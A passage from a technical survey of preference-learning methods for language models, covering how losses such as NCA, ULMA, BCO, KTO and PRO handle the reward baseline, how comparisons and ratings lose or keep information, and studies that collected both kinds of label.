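Adding the same amount to every implicit reward leaves the InfoNCA loss unchanged, so the baseline cancels as it does in DPO. With two responses and α close to zero, InfoNCA becomes DPO. InfoNCA also lets the probabilities of all the responses fall together, which NCA prevents by giving each response an absolute target.

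Although each label applies to a single response, both losses need several responses to the same prompt for the model to learn from the ratings. With only one response (*K* = 1), the weight is 1 whatever the rating, and the two terms of NCA balance when the response's probability does not change.

The estimate of Z(x) can also be poor when α is small, because it uses only four samples. The derivation assumes that the responses come from the reference model, but those in UltraFeedback come from other models. If those responses are better than the reference model's own, the estimated baseline is too high, and training may make a response less probable when the model should write it more often.

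### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Binary labels are the cheapest to collect. Cai, Song and colleagues (2023), in *ULMA*, start from an assumption similar to the Bradley-Terry model: the chance of a thumbs up is a logistic function of the reward. Writing the reward in terms of the language model then gives

$$P(\text{thumbs up}\mid x,y)=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)\big)$$

This formula keeps Z(x), which cancels out in a paired comparison. The zero point of the reward also matters, because a reward of zero means an even chance of a thumbs up.

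Cai and colleagues propose a pointwise version of DPO based on this probability and extend it to continuous labels. They observe that training on a positive example resembles supervised fine-tuning with a varying weight. In unified language model alignment (ULMA), they replace the loss for positive examples with the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log π_θ(y|x), and keep the penalty for moving away from the reference model only for negative examples. A developer can therefore mix human-written example answers with labelled responses in one training stage.

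The positive part of ULMA needs no baseline because it imitates the response instead of fitting a reward. This makes sense if the positive examples are excellent. It is riskier with thumbs-up ratings from users, who may approve of an answer that is only adequate. If both bread answers get a thumbs up, the model learns to write each about as often as it appears in the data, so if most answers in the dataset were detailed, the model would mostly write detailed answers.

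*One threshold for the dataset.* Binary classifier optimisation (BCO), from Jung and colleagues, trains the implicit reward to separate responses with a thumbs up from those with a thumbs down. A single number δ, the reward shift, takes the place of the baseline:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{up}}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r-\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{down}}\big[\omega(x)\log\sigma(\delta-\hat r)\big]$$

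The shift is halfway between the average implicit rewards of the positive and negative examples, and training updates it as a moving average. The weight ω(x) corrects for differences between the prompts in the two groups.

Jung and colleagues justify the loss by proving that, on paired data, it is always larger than the DPO loss. For any two numbers *a* and *b*,

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})=1+e^{-(a+b)}+e^{-a}+e^{-b}>1+e^{-(a+b)}$$

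If *a* is r̂(x,y_w) − δ and *b* is δ − r̂(x,y_l), then the logarithm of the left side is the BCO loss for the pair with a weight of 1, and the logarithm of the right side is the DPO loss. The shift δ cancels in *a* + *b*, so the result holds for any δ. The extra terms are smallest when δ is halfway between the two implicit rewards, which explains the choice of shift. Reducing the BCO loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, but minimizing the two losses need not produce the same model.

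The proof assumes that positive and negative examples come from the same prompts. Jung and colleagues describe a model that writes well but codes badly, so most thumbs up go to writing and most thumbs down to coding. The weight ω(x) corrects for this by counting a thumbs down more heavily when similar prompts usually get a thumbs up. A small classifier estimates the weight from the text of the prompt. If the classifier gives a prompt an 80% chance of belonging to the positive group, a thumbs down on it gets a weight of 4. At 10%, the weight is 0.11. The weighting keeps the model from learning that coding answers are bad in general, but it also reduces the influence of complaints about the tasks the model does worst.

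*A threshold from prospect theory.* The loss in Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, comes from a theory of how people value gambles. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each further gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses usually matter more than gains of the same size. KTO applies this to the log-ratio of a response, using a logistic curve in place of Kahneman and Tversky's original function, which made training numerically unstable:

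$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\hat r-\beta z_0)&\text{thumbs up}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta z_0-\hat r)&\text{thumbs down}\end{cases}$$

The weight λ_y is λ_D for desirable examples and λ_U for undesirable ones. If there are ten times as many thumbs down as thumbs up, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_U to 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. Ratings can also be used, by labelling scores above a cut-off desirable and those below it undesirable, with larger weights for scores further from the cut-off.

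The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model, which equals the average log-ratio of the trained model's own responses. If KTO calculated z₀ separately for each prompt, subtracting it from a response's log-ratio would cancel Z(x) at the optimal model, because both contain the term −log Z(x). But that would require sampling responses from the model in training. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, replaces a negative average with zero, and uses the result for every example in the batch.

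In practice, KTO subtracts one shared number that was not meant to estimate Z(x), so differences in Z(x) between prompts remain. Papers therefore describe its treatment of Z(x) differently. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* describes KTO as assuming a constant Z for every prompt in a batch, while Matrenok and colleagues write that it drops Z.

When a label contradicts the model, BCO updates the model much more strongly than KTO does. Suppose a response with a thumbs up has an implicit reward 5 below the threshold. With equal weights, the slope that raises its probability is 0.993 in BCO and 0.007 in KTO, because KTO's logistic curve is flat at both ends. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection from mistaken labels, but acknowledge that KTO may also learn little from correct examples that are hard to learn. To counter this, they suggest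 a lower beta and more passes through the data. Guo and colleagues suspect that the flat curve also causes trouble late in training, when updates on other examples may have made a good response so improbable that KTO can no longer restore it.

When people disagree about which of two responses is better, KTO and DPO can favour different ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update with equal weights makes the majority's choice relatively more probable. The optimal DPO model may still produce the minority's choice more often if the reference model strongly favoured it. With a 60–40 split and a beta of 0.1, this happens when the reference model makes the minority's choice more than about 58 times as probable as the majority's. They count this result in KTO's favour, but also warn that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. For example, if 60% of users want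 detail, the update favours detailed answers at the expense of users who want short ones.

BCO and KTO push up the probability of every response with a thumbs up, even when the optimal model would lower it. In the three-response example, suppose an annotator gives A and B a thumbs up and C a thumbs down. The optimal model lowers B's probability from 0.3 to 0.173, because B is worse than what the model can usually achieve on that prompt, but both losses push it up. The threshold changes only how strongly they do so. DRO and QRPO, in contrast, can lower the probability of a response with a fairly good score.

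### Splitting the DPO loss

Guo and colleagues take a different approach with proximalized preference optimisation (PRO). They prove that if one averages the DPO loss over all pairs of responses, it has the same gradient as the following loss with α equal to 1:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\sigma(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2))\big)\Big]$$

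The score *s(y)* is the chance that *y* beats a randomly chosen response, minus one half. A response that wins 80% of its comparisons has a score of 0.3. The first term raises or lowers the probability of each response separately. The second term measures how far the model's implicit rewards move the predicted chance of preferring one response over another from 50%, so it grows as the rewards of the two responses move apart.

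Only the first term uses labels, so a thumbs up or a rating can replace the score from comparisons, provided the labels average zero. The second term can include unlabelled responses. Ordinary DPO calculates both terms from the labelled pair alone, so the probabilities of both responses can fall together. Guo and colleagues attribute this known fault to leaving out unlabelled responses.

Including every unlabelled response one by one is impossible, so PRO treats them all as one large "hyper response". Its probability is simply one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. Any single answer of ordinary length has a tiny probability, which means that the hyper response has a probability close to one before and after training and an implicit reward close to zero. In their experiments, Guo and colleagues set it to exactly zero. For one labelled response, the loss then becomes

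$$-\beta\,s\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big[\log\sigma(\hat r)+\log\sigma(-\hat r)\Big]$$

PRO's loss is lowest where σ(r̂) equals ½ + s/α. If s is ½ for a thumbs up and −½ for a thumbs down, and α is 2.5, the target implicit rewards are 0.85 and −0.85. PRO stops changing the reward once it reaches the target, while BCO and KTO keep raising or lowering it if the labels are consistent. With α at 1 or below, PRO has no finite target for these labels either.

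The baseline is now zero, so a response with a neutral label should keep its probability. In theory, PRO treats the average label for a prompt as neutral and subtracts it from each label, but with one response per prompt the result would always be zero. The binary version therefore uses the label itself, and Guo and colleagues reweight unbalanced data so that thumbs up and thumbs down count equally. As with BCO, this balances the whole dataset, not each prompt. For ratings, PRO uses several responses to each prompt, as NCA does.

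### Lenient raters and easy prompts

A lenient rater or an easy prompt may add a point to the rating of every response to that prompt, which leaves the optimal model unchanged. The training methods differ in whether they preserve this property:

| Method | What replaces β log Z(x) | Effect of adding a point to all ratings for one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Regression reward model and reinforcement learning | Nothing, because the model trains on its own responses | None on the optimal model |
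| DRO | A learned V(x) | None if V can predict the change from the prompt; otherwise the responses become too probable |
| QRPO | A known constant | None if the same scorer rates the reference model's responses |
| NCA | An average over the prompt's scored responses | None |
| BCO and KTO, with ratings cut into thumbs | One threshold for a dataset or batch | Some labels may change from down to up |
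| PRO with binary labels | Zero | Some labels may change from down to up |

DRO can adjust for an easy prompt more readily than for a lenient rater, since the prompt's text may reveal its difficulty but not who rated the response. Cut-offs that turn ratings into thumbs up or down handle neither well. If a developer counts ratings of 3 or more as a thumbs up, a lenient annotator who rates the bread answers 5 and 4 gives both a thumbs up, while a strict one who rates them 2 and 1 gives both a thumbs down. Both annotators prefer the same answer by the same margin, but BCO and KTO would raise the probability of both answers when trained on the lenient annotator's labels and lower it when trained on the strict one's.

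Ethayarajh and colleagues defend this sensitivity to the level. They prove that two reward functions can imply the same comparisons and the same optimal model but different values for the person, as KTO defines it. The level is useful if it reflects satisfaction but misleading if it reflects only a rater's habits or an easy question, and a single thumbs up doesn't show which.

None of these methods removes the error if different people rate the responses to one prompt. When a lenient annotator gives the detailed bread answer a 5 and a strict one gives the concise answer a 3, the gap may come entirely from how strictly the two annotators rate. Both answers have the same prompt baseline, so even a perfect estimate of it would leave the gap. Converting the two ratings into a DPO pair would also keep the error. To avoid it, developers need to have the same person judge both answers or estimate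 how strict each annotator is.

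## What comparisons and a single reward leave undetermined

Comparing two answers directly avoids the problem that some raters are stricter than others. But an ordinary comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred answer is, or whether other people would agree. Collecting more comparisons can't recover all of this information. Ratings keep more of it, but averaging them into one reward also discards the disagreement between people.

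### Agreement on every comparison

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can always select the model a developer would most prefer. A developer's choice between two models depends on which one answers each prompt better and on how much each improvement matters, but comparisons between answers to the same prompt show only which answer is better.

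The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks about a drug dose and the other about bread dough. A careful model gives the better answer about the dose, and a stylish model gives the better answer about bread. A hospital and a cookery website agree on both comparisons. The hospital still prefers the careful model overall, because a wrong dose is dangerous, while the website prefers the stylish one. Their comparison data are identical, so an algorithm must choose the same model for both, and one of them gets the model it doesn't prefer. More comparisons don't help if the hospital and the website agree on those too.

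This rules out a guarantee, but an algorithm could still choose well most of the time, for example if most improvements matter about equally. Comparisons are also enough if one available model gives the best answer to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum argue that real training does involve trade-offs between prompts. They tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run, and for 27% of the examples the loss rose above its starting value even though the overall loss fell. Trade-offs between prompts would produce this pattern, but so could noisy or limited training data.

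A plain "better" label omits how much better one answer is, and the KL-penalised objective depends on that difference even for a single prompt. For example, with a beta of 1 and a reference model that writes two answers equally often, the better answer should have a probability of 73% if its reward is 1 higher and 95% if it is 3 higher.

### Estimating sizes from choice frequencies

Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons can show the size of a preference through how often people choose each answer. But Whitfill and Slocum argue that most datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, which is not enough to estimate that frequency.

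That answer is not decisive, because a reward model pools information from similar pairs. Thousands of single judgements on different pairs could show, for instance, that people choose the more accurate answer 90% of the time. Another of their objections is harder to meet. Nearly everyone would choose a correctly spelled answer over the same answer with an obvious spelling mistake, and sound medical advice over dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100%, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as about equally large. The frequency measures how consistently people prefer an answer, which can be very different from how much they care.

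### Ratings and prices

Ordinary ratings are not cardinal in the required sense either. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, an answer rated 1 out of 5 is not one fifth as good as an answer rated 5. In their example, correcting a medical error is worth 100 and each of two stylistic improvements is worth 0.2. On a five-point scale, an improvement can only be between 1 and 4 points. If the medical correction raises a rating from 1 to 5 and each stylistic improvement raises one from 4 to 5, the model that makes the correction leads by 4 points to 2. If we counted wins instead, the model with better style would lead by 2 to 1. With five stylistic improvements, it would also lead on ratings, by 5 points to 4, although those improvements would be worth only 1 in total and the medical correction 100.

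Whitfill and Slocum instead ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements for training. They prove that fitting a reward model to these amounts and maximising the average reward selects the best available model. They assume that the data cover every prompt and pair of responses, and that each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator.

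These labels compare two responses and record how strongly one is preferred. They don't show whether either response is good, but in theory only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter. The theorem therefore supports recording the size of a preference on a scale that works across prompts, but not judging responses one at a time.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) labels preferences as strong or weak because people find exact values hard to report. These labels would distinguish the medical correction from the stylistic changes, but not an improvement worth 100 from one worth 10 if annotators called both strong.

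### Noise in scores and comparisons

Statisticians have also studied which kind of label gives better estimates when every item has one true quality. One argument for scores is that they can be converted into comparisons, but not the reverse. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this argument in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task had 100 participants, who either gave numerical answers or chose the larger of two quantities. The researchers then converted the numerical answers into comparisons and counted the errors.

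Direct comparisons had a lower error rate than converted scores in all seven tasks. The rates were 17% and 46% for distances between cities, and 13% and 17% for ages judged from photographs. People evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting, so a direct comparison can be more reliable than one calculated from scores.

The advantage was smaller in the two tasks most like judging a chatbot's answers, which were assessing advertising taglines and the relevance of image search results. Neither task had correct answers, so the researchers measured how often participants disagreed. For taglines, the disagreement rate was 29% with comparisons and 31% with scores. For search results, it was 22% with comparisons and 27% with scores.

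Participants also finished the comparison version sooner in every task, taking 251 seconds instead of 342 for the taglines. But that version presented the questions in pairs, so if each question appeared in only one pair, these participants gave half as many answers and took longer to compare two taglines than to score one.

Lower noise does not settle the matter, because a comparison gives only one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can give more. Shah and colleagues therefore calculated the error of the best possible estimate in the worst case. For *n* labels spread evenly over *d* items, the squared error per item is

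$$\text{scores: }\ \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: between }\ 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\ \text{ and }\ \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here σ_c is the noise in a score and σ_o is the noise in a comparison. The factor κ is at most ¼ and shrinks when the items differ greatly in quality relative to the noise. As the number of labels grows, both errors fall at the same rate, so the better choice depends on how noisy each kind of label is.

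The formulas are too loose to give a useful threshold. They guarantee that comparisons do better only if σ_o is less than about a ninth of σ_c, and that scores do better only if σ_o is more than about 70 times σ_c. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing.

Developers can also collect both comparisons and ratings. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) write in *The Benefits of Diversity* that most published studies favour comparisons, and that they know of only one, by Wang and Shah (2019), that argues the opposite. Their method treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality, so both kinds of label inform one set of scores. In simulations with a fixed budget, a mixture worked best when the order of the top items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those items. This is plausible for chatbots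 too, since many good answers may already have the highest rating.

### One reward for people who disagree

Whitfill and Slocum consider the preferences of a single developer, and Shah and colleagues assume one true quality per item. Preference data usually come from many people, who may want different things. Suppose 70% of judgements favour the detailed bread answer and 30% favour the concise one. The Bradley-Terry model fits this split with a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), which is ln(7/3) or about 0.85. If the reference model writes each answer half the time, the optimal model's probabilities satisfy

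$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{detailed})}{\pi^*(\text{concise})}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\ln(7/3)}{\beta}\right)=\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The share of concise answers therefore depends heavily on beta:

| Beta | Concise answers after a 70–30 split | Concise answers after a 55–45 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% |
| 0.5 | about 16% | about 40% |
| 0.1 | about 0.02% | about 12% |

With a beta of 1, three in ten of the model's answers are concise, matching the share of judgements that favoured the concise answer. With a beta of 0.1, which is common for DPO, only about one in 4,800 is. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that a weak penalty can magnify small differences in reward in this way.

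RLHF and DPO lead to the same percentages. In RLHF, the reward model learns the gap of 0.85. DPO fits the same gap with the implicit reward, so with a beta of 0.1 the log-ratios of the two answers must differ by about 8.5. These percentages describe the minimum of the loss. A developer may get different ones, because a real training run may stop before that point and a network cannot adjust each prompt independently.

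Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce several annotators' judgements to the majority's choice before training. The 70–30 split then becomes 100–0. No finite reward gap fits that split exactly, so continued training pushes the concise answer's probability towards zero at any beta.

Averaging ratings into one reward has much the same effect. Suppose 70% of people rate the detailed answer 5 and the concise one 3, while the other 30% do the reverse. The detailed answer then averages 4.4 and the concise one 3.6. With a gap of 0.8, the concise answer has a probability of 31% at a beta of 1 and about 0.03% at a beta of 0.1.

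Ratings can, however, change which answer wins. If the 70% prefer detail only slightly, by 4 to 3, and the 30% strongly prefer brevity, by 5 to 1, the averages are 3.1 for the detailed answer and 3.6 for the concise one. At a beta of 0.1, the model would write the detailed answer less than 1% of the time. The ratings reflect how strongly the minority prefers brevity, but the model still writes almost only one kind of answer. It would keep writing both only if their average labels were nearly equal, as when everyone gives both answers a thumbs up.

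### Compromise answers

Given unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry model ranks three or more answers by their Borda count, a voting score that here means the chance of being preferred to an answer drawn at random from the dataset. Halpern and colleagues explain that this favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others dislike.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with summaries of different lengths and three equally large groups of users:

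| Summary | Reward for users who want length | Reward for users who want brevity | Reward for users who want a medium length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. Two of the three groups mildly prefer it to the short summary, and their votes slightly outweigh the strong preference of the group that wants brevity. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same general fault, that standard fitting gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

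In this example, the fitted reward for the medium summary is only 0.013 higher than for the other two. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference model that writes all three equally often, a model trained with DPO would write the medium summary 36% of the time. Maximising the average reward with the same penalty would reduce that share to about 2% and split the rest equally between short and long. DPO's main failure here is that it hardly changes the model, because the strong preferences for short and long summaries cancel out.

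The Borda count also depends on which answers the developer included in the data. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even though no user's preferences change. A developer who samples many versions of a detailed answer could therefore affect how the reward model ranks a concise one.

### What a 70–30 split can mean

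The same split can come from very different groups of people. In each of the following, 70% of annotators choose the detailed answer when they have to pick one:

| Annotators | Change their choice when asked again | Declare a tie if allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards detail and chooses it seven times in ten | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always want detail and 30% always want brevity | 0% | 0% |
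| 40% always want detail and 60% have no preference and choose at random | 30% | 60% |

A separate concise version would be most useful if 30% of people always want brevity, whereas if everyone leans the same way, the concise choices are just noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish such cases, however many a developer collects. Developers can allow ties to learn how many people have no preference, and ask the same person twice to learn how much of the disagreement is lasting. Two different annotators disagree 42% of the time in all three groups, and the further below 42% the rate at which individuals contradict themselves, the more lasting the disagreement.

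Asking an annotator the same question twice works only if the second answer is independent of the first. Annotators who remember their choice will probably repeat it, which would make random choices look like firm preferences. The method also needs many labels. Saravanan and colleagues tested it on simulated data with 512 anonymous labels for each question and up to 64 repeated pairs. Real datasets often have only one label per comparison, so developers would have to combine the results for similar questions.

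A single annotator can also be torn between two answers, preferring one for its accuracy and the other for its brevity. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) argues that forced choices hide this indecision. They may also distort the estimate of the person's priorities if the person settles on an answer in a way that violates the statistical model's assumptions.

Asking about more varied pairs doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies the case in which each user makes one comparison and the developer doesn't know the user's type. The paper assumes that a user's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as length or accuracy. If half the users have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite weights, every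 pair of responses splits them 50–50, just as it would split a population with no preferences at all. More generally, equal-sized groups with equally strong but opposite preferences cancel out in every comparison.

Choices among three responses can reveal groups of users with opposite preferences. Suppose half the users gain 3 units of reward for each step from a short response to a medium one to a long one, and the other half lose 3. Every paired comparison splits 50–50. But when users choose among all three, fewer than 5% choose the medium response, and the rest divide equally between short and long. Users with no preference would choose each response a third of the time.

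Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from an econometric theorem by Fox and colleagues (2012). If infinitely many users each choose once among at least three responses, their choices determine a unique distribution of preferences. The theorem requires that the responses vary enough and that users' preferences are unrelated to the responses they see. Chat logs may violate the second condition, since people who like short answers may also ask different questions. Another solution is to collect many comparisons from each user, but the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward.

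Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and took one choice from each user. Their method, EM-DPO, estimates which users belong together and trains a separate model for each group. For the opposite personalities, the best model predicted 58% of preferences correctly after training on three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% after training on pairs. For the third personality, accuracy was 63% with three-way choices and 65% with pairs. Models trained with the true groups known reached 76% and 77% for the opposite personalities, so three-way choices achieved only a small part of the improvement that is possible in theory.

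A developer who wants one model for everyone also needs information about annotators. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons are not enough to identify the response with the highest average reward across users. Knowing which two comparisons came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO, because it shows how much preferences vary between people.

An exact correction is possible if users of every type judge each pair, but it can use only the pairs on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no direct loss that depends on the responses only through the model's probabilities can do better. They tested the method on a dataset of chatbot dialogues, relabelled to simulate users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A Llama-3-8B model trained with ordinary DPO ranked two responses in the same order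 as the average reward in 67.4% of test cases, compared with 71.7% for one trained on agreed labels. The agreed labels required more judgements, because the researchers resampled each group's choice until all three matched.

### When the model can tell which answer a user wants

A model may be right to write almost no concise answers. Suppose 70% of users want detail, 30% want brevity, and nothing in the prompt shows which a user wants. Always giving the detailed answer satisfies 70% of users, while choosing at random in the same 70–30 proportion satisfies only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If both groups care equally, the model should always give the detailed answer.

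A single reward can reflect different users' preferences if they state them in the prompt, because the reward depends on the prompt as well as the response. It can rank the detailed answer higher for "Why does dough rest?" and the concise one higher for "Why does dough rest? One sentence, please." Both RLHF and DPO can in principle learn this difference if their data include such requests. Attribute-conditioned training supplies the preference as a separate input, such as a requested verbosity of 1.

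Labelling several qualities does not by itself let users choose how a model balances them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, note that one score generally cannot match the rankings for helpfulness, factuality and safety when these conflict. They mix the rankings with random weights during training and propose that users set the weights afterwards. But in the loss as they write it, the model's probabilities depend only on the prompt, not on these weights. Averaging that loss over random weights is the same as training on one fixed mixture, so users can control the balance only if the model also receives the weights as an input.

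## Studies that collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses

If the format of preference data matters, people should judge the same responses differently when rating them than when comparing them, and models trained on the two kinds of label should differ. Most public datasets can't be used to test this because they contain only one kind of label, and two datasets with different prompts and responses differ in much more than format. A few studies have collected both ratings and comparisons of the same responses, which keeps the responses constant, but the annotators, the number of labels and the training loss can still vary.

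### How often the two formats disagree

In an early study, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated the responses from 1 to 7 and separately compared them in pairs, and people did the same for a smaller set. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons and checked them against the direct ones.

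The two formats gave different verdicts in 59.4% of 500 human comparisons and 58% of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures, but its table of results gives them in this order.) Most of the mismatches involved a tie:

| Ratings and direct comparison | Humans | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
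| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

GPT-3.5 gave most responses a 5 or a 6, so 57% of its pairs tied on ratings. For direct comparisons, the researchers asked it to compare each pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time, and recorded a tie if its answer changed. Many of these ties may therefore reflect sensitivity to order rather than a judgement that the responses were equally good.

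Ties explain only part of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons. When both formats produced a winner, the winners matched in only 66% of human cases and 62% of GPT-3.5 cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

These figures are less striking given how often annotators disagree within a single format. The researchers also compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side chose "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the human ratings against the human comparisons by the same rule gives 63.1%, so changing the format altered the verdicts about as much as changing the annotator did. People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called a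 response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Noise could therefore explain much of the mismatch between formats, especially since Bansal, Dang and Grover found that the mismatch was concentrated among responses of similar quality.

If the format had an effect beyond noise, annotators would reward different qualities in each format, but the evidence for this is inconsistent. According to the paper's abstract, annotators give denser responses higher ratings but prefer accurate responses in comparisons. In an example from the main text, however, the annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated them marked it down. Preferred and rejected responses in the comparisons had about the same average length, but Alpaca's responses were limited to 128 tokens, so detailed and concise answers could not differ much.

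The researchers also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses, and people judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. In direct comparisons, Alpaca's ordinary responses won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's picks 39.2% and the comparison model's picks 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the ratings model's picks improved on ordinary Alpaca by 5 points and the comparison model's by 4.3.

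The paper concludes that each form of evaluation favours the model trained on the same format, but its results support this only for comparisons. The comparison model did better when people compared responses, while the two models did about equally well when people rated them. The difference under ratings was 0.7 points, which is well within chance because the sampling error of a win rate over 553 instructions is about 2 points. The same pattern appeared when the researchers converted the ratings into pairs before training, which suggests that it came from the labels and not from the regression loss. Collecting the comparisons from GPT-3.5 cost $600, against $150 for the ratings.

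### Both labels from the same annotators

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues collected ratings and comparisons in a single task. Three to five annotators rated both responses to a prompt, then chose one and indicated how strongly they preferred it. The researchers kept the three most similar preferences for each pair and rounded their average. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which these three differed widely and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs.

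The formats agree closely in this dataset, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two responses' helpfulness ratings and the strength of the preference. But the same people gave both the ratings and the preferences, and someone who has just rated two responses 4 and 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Averaging over several people also removes much of the noise. The correlation is therefore not evidence of how well the formats would agree if different people supplied the ratings and the preferences, or if the same people supplied them on different days.

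Even when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The paper takes this as evidence that comparisons separate responses more finely than a five-point scale can. But its procedure could produce much of this consistency by chance. Annotators can't declare a tie, so if they see no difference between two responses, they may pick one at random as slightly better. Three annotators would then all pick the same response 25% of the time. When there are more than three annotators, the procedure keeps only the three most similar preferences. These would all favor the same response 62.5% of the time with four annotators, and always with five. The reported 45.5% falls within this range.

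*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that comparisons are more consistent than ratings. In the study, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each expert rated paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means that all experts produced the same ranking. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. Part of the difference may come from the coarse rating scale, since five scores cannot put 50 paintings in order without many ties.

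Zhao and colleagues still found the ratings useful, because comparisons alone do not place paintings from different categories on a common scale. They fixed the positions of paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on and used the comparisons to order the rest. How far this carries over to chatbot answers is uncertain. The advantage of comparisons tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, so it might be smaller for factual accuracy than for style.

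### Reward models trained on each format

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used their two sets of labels to train reward models from the same starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Besides the plain Bradley-Terry loss and Llama 2's version with a wider gap for stronger preferences, they tested a new loss that multiplies the plain one by the strength of the preference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scaled}}=-m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

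Here *m* is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so a pair with a strong preference counts as much as three with a slight one. The models' accuracy on RewardBench was as follows:

| Training labels | Loss for the comparisons | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | None | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings | None | 93.0 |
| Comparisons | Plain | 91.5 |
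| Comparisons | Wider gap | 91.5 |
| Comparisons | Weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Plain | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Wider gap | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons | Weighted by strength | 93.7 |

On RewardBench, the best model trained on ratings and the best trained only on comparisons differ by 0.3 points, less than the sampling error of about half a point. This is more notable because RewardBench consists of pairs, which might be expected to favour training on comparisons.

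The paper concludes that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. The plain Bradley-Terry model ignores the strength of preferences, and its 1.5-point deficit fits this conclusion. But the version with a wider gap does use the strength, and it scored no better than the plain one. The loss therefore has to use the information well, and a developer with a less suitable loss might wrongly blame the format for poor results.

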